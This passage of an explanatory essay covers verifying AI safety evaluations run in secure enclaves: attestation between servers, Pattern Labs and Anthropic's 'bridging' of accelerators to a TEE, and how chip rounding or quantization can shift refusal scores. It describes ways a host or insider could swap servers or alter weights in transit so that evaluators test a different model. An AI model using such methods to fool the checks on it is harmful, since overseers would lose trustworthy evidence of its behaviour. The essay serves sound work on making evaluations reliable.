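The servers must also check one another. Otherwise the host could replace one of the four servers with an ordinary machine that altered its share of each calculation, and use a genuine server elsewhere to supply the attestation. To prevent this, each server can put a new public key in its signed report and accept data from the other three only after checking their reports and keys. Google's TPU servers do something similar, but Borg Prime does the checking. In an evaluation, the measured software on each server could do it instead.

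### Anthropic's design for chips without built-in support

In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic described two ways to attach an accelerator that has no confidential mode to a TEE on the server's processor. They call this bridging.

In the stricter version, the hardware lets only the TEE communicate with the accelerator. The TEE writes the weights and prompts into memory that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator writes its answers into separate memory that only the TEE can read. In the simpler version, the whole VM is the TEE and the accelerator belongs to it. This needs no special memory, but a reviewer has to examine the entire operating system, since a flaw anywhere in it could expose the model.

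The paper warns that bridging is "not airtight". Data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator, where the TEE's memory encryption does not protect it. The accelerator must also isolate its memory and disable its debugging tools. The paper does not cover links between accelerators, so its design does not address a model spread over sixteen chips.

For an evaluation, bridging means trusting the cloud company in several ways:

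- It has kept the attestation key secret and measures the software correctly.
- Its hardware really does stop other programs from reaching the accelerator.
- The accelerator runs the firmware that the company says it runs.
- Nobody in the building has tampered with the path between the two chips.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote mainly about secrecy, but a failure of the last condition is worse in a safety test. After the loader has hashed the weights, someone with a device on the path to the accelerator could change a few of them in transit. The signed report would still contain the committed hash, but the accelerator would run a different model. On an H100, the encryption between processor and GPU should expose the change.

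The paper also sketches a stronger design than the H100's, in which the accelerator holds the decryption key and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. A forged CPU attestation quote would then not be enough to steal the weights. This design would not fully protect a safety evaluation, because the harness normally runs on the CPU and someone would still have to prove which harness ran.

Bridging seems good enough for a voluntary test on Trainium, where AWS is the host and Anthropic the developer, provided the published result identifies whose assurances it relies on. It is a poor fit for Gemini on TPUs, because every item on the list would be a promise by Google.

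### Why identical weights can give different answers

A developer can avoid these problems by moving the model to a GPU enclave, but then the test runs on a different type of chip from the public service, and the model's answers can differ even if the weights are identical.

Different chips can get different totals from the same numbers because they round as they add. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds millions of numbers for each token, and different chips add them in different orders to suit their circuits.

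The order can also change on a single chip. A kernel, a small program for one type of calculation, may divide its work differently when the server is processing more requests at once. The same question can therefore get different answers depending on how busy the server is.

Usually none of this changes the next word, because one candidate scores far higher than the rest. It can when two are almost tied. Suppose a model scores "Sorry" 0.02 above "Sure", and rounding moves it to 0.02 below. If the software always picks the higher score, the model switches from refusing to complying. If it picks at random according to the scores, as most public services do, the chance of "Sorry" falls only from about 50.5% to 49.5%.

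Mixture-of-experts models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite can also amplify tiny rounding differences, because they choose the subnetworks for each token by comparing scores. When two scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different subnetwork.

Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can change completely. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming out differently, 63% of 1,000-token answers would diverge somewhere. Most of these changes would not affect a safety score, since a reworded refusal still counts as a refusal. Agentic tests are more sensitive to them, because an early change can lead the model to run a different command, which affects all the results it gets afterwards.

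### When a change of chip can move a safety score

In the Cambridge tests, the MMLU accuracy of the same 4-bit Llama varied by four points between the enclave and two ordinary processor set-ups. With 500 questions, the difference between two independent runs of one model has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the experiment can't show that any of the machines made the model better or worse. Under a strict limit, however, random variation can decide whether a model passes. If the limit had been 10 toxic answers in 500, the model would have passed on the ordinary four-core machine, where it gave 10, and failed in the enclave, where it gave 12.

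Developers draw conclusions from differences of this size. In its model card for Flash-Lite, Google reports changes of 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points from the previous version in automated safety tests. Google says it expects some variation in these tests and reviews flagged answers by hand. If one version had run on a TPU and the other in a GPU enclave, nobody could safely attribute a one-point change to the model.

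A model's settings can affect evaluation results more than the chip it runs on. Flash-Lite lets developers turn its "thinking" on or off, which changes how much it reasons before answering. Compared with the previous version, its rate of policy violations in text rose by 1.2 points with thinking off and by 3.7 points with it on. *Double Blind Evals* doesn't report which setting the evaluators used. An evaluator who found a gap of 2.5 points between the enclave and the public service should compare their settings before attributing the gap to the hardware.

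Changing chips is most dangerous when the number format also changes. A developer might compress a model to 8 or 4 bits to fit it into the enclave, or because the new chip is faster in that format. Compression can consistently lower refusal rates, as the tests of quantized models showed, whereas random rounding pushes some answers one way and some the other.

Converting a model's weights for a different chip can break the proof even when the conversion is harmless, because the chip may need the weights in a different order and reordering them changes the file's hash. The enclave should therefore hash the developer's original file first and then convert it with a program that the reviewer has read.

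To test whether the chip affects the results, an evaluator can run the same public questions in the enclave and on the public service, with the same settings and number format. She should first run them twice on one system to see how many verdicts change by chance. Suppose 20 verdicts then differ between the enclave and the public service. If 10 went from safe to harmful and 10 the other way, the score is the same and the change of chip probably did no harm. If 18 went the same way, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 2,500 tries.

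Detecting a small bias takes many questions. If about 5% of answers are harmful, it takes roughly 3,800 answers from each system for a one-percentage-point difference to reach two standard errors. Asking both systems the same questions usually reduces that number.

Google, or whoever runs the public service, could run a more sensitive test by feeding an answer recorded in the enclave to the model on a TPU, one token at a time, and comparing the scores that the two chips gave each token. Because both chips would process the same text, an early difference could not change the tokens that follow. Rounding should produce small score differences in both directions, whereas a different model would often give other tokens the highest scores.

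Software that always adds numbers in the same order can also make repeated runs on one type of chip identical, though it runs somewhat slower. It would not make a TPU's results match an H100's unless both chips added in the same order and rounded the same way.

All these comparisons have to use questions the evaluator is willing to reveal, because the developer runs the public service and can see the questions sent to it. The evaluator can keep her secret questions for the enclave and publish the score on them alongside the comparison, for example "12% harmful in the enclave; on 3,800 public questions, the enclave and the public service differed by less than one point".
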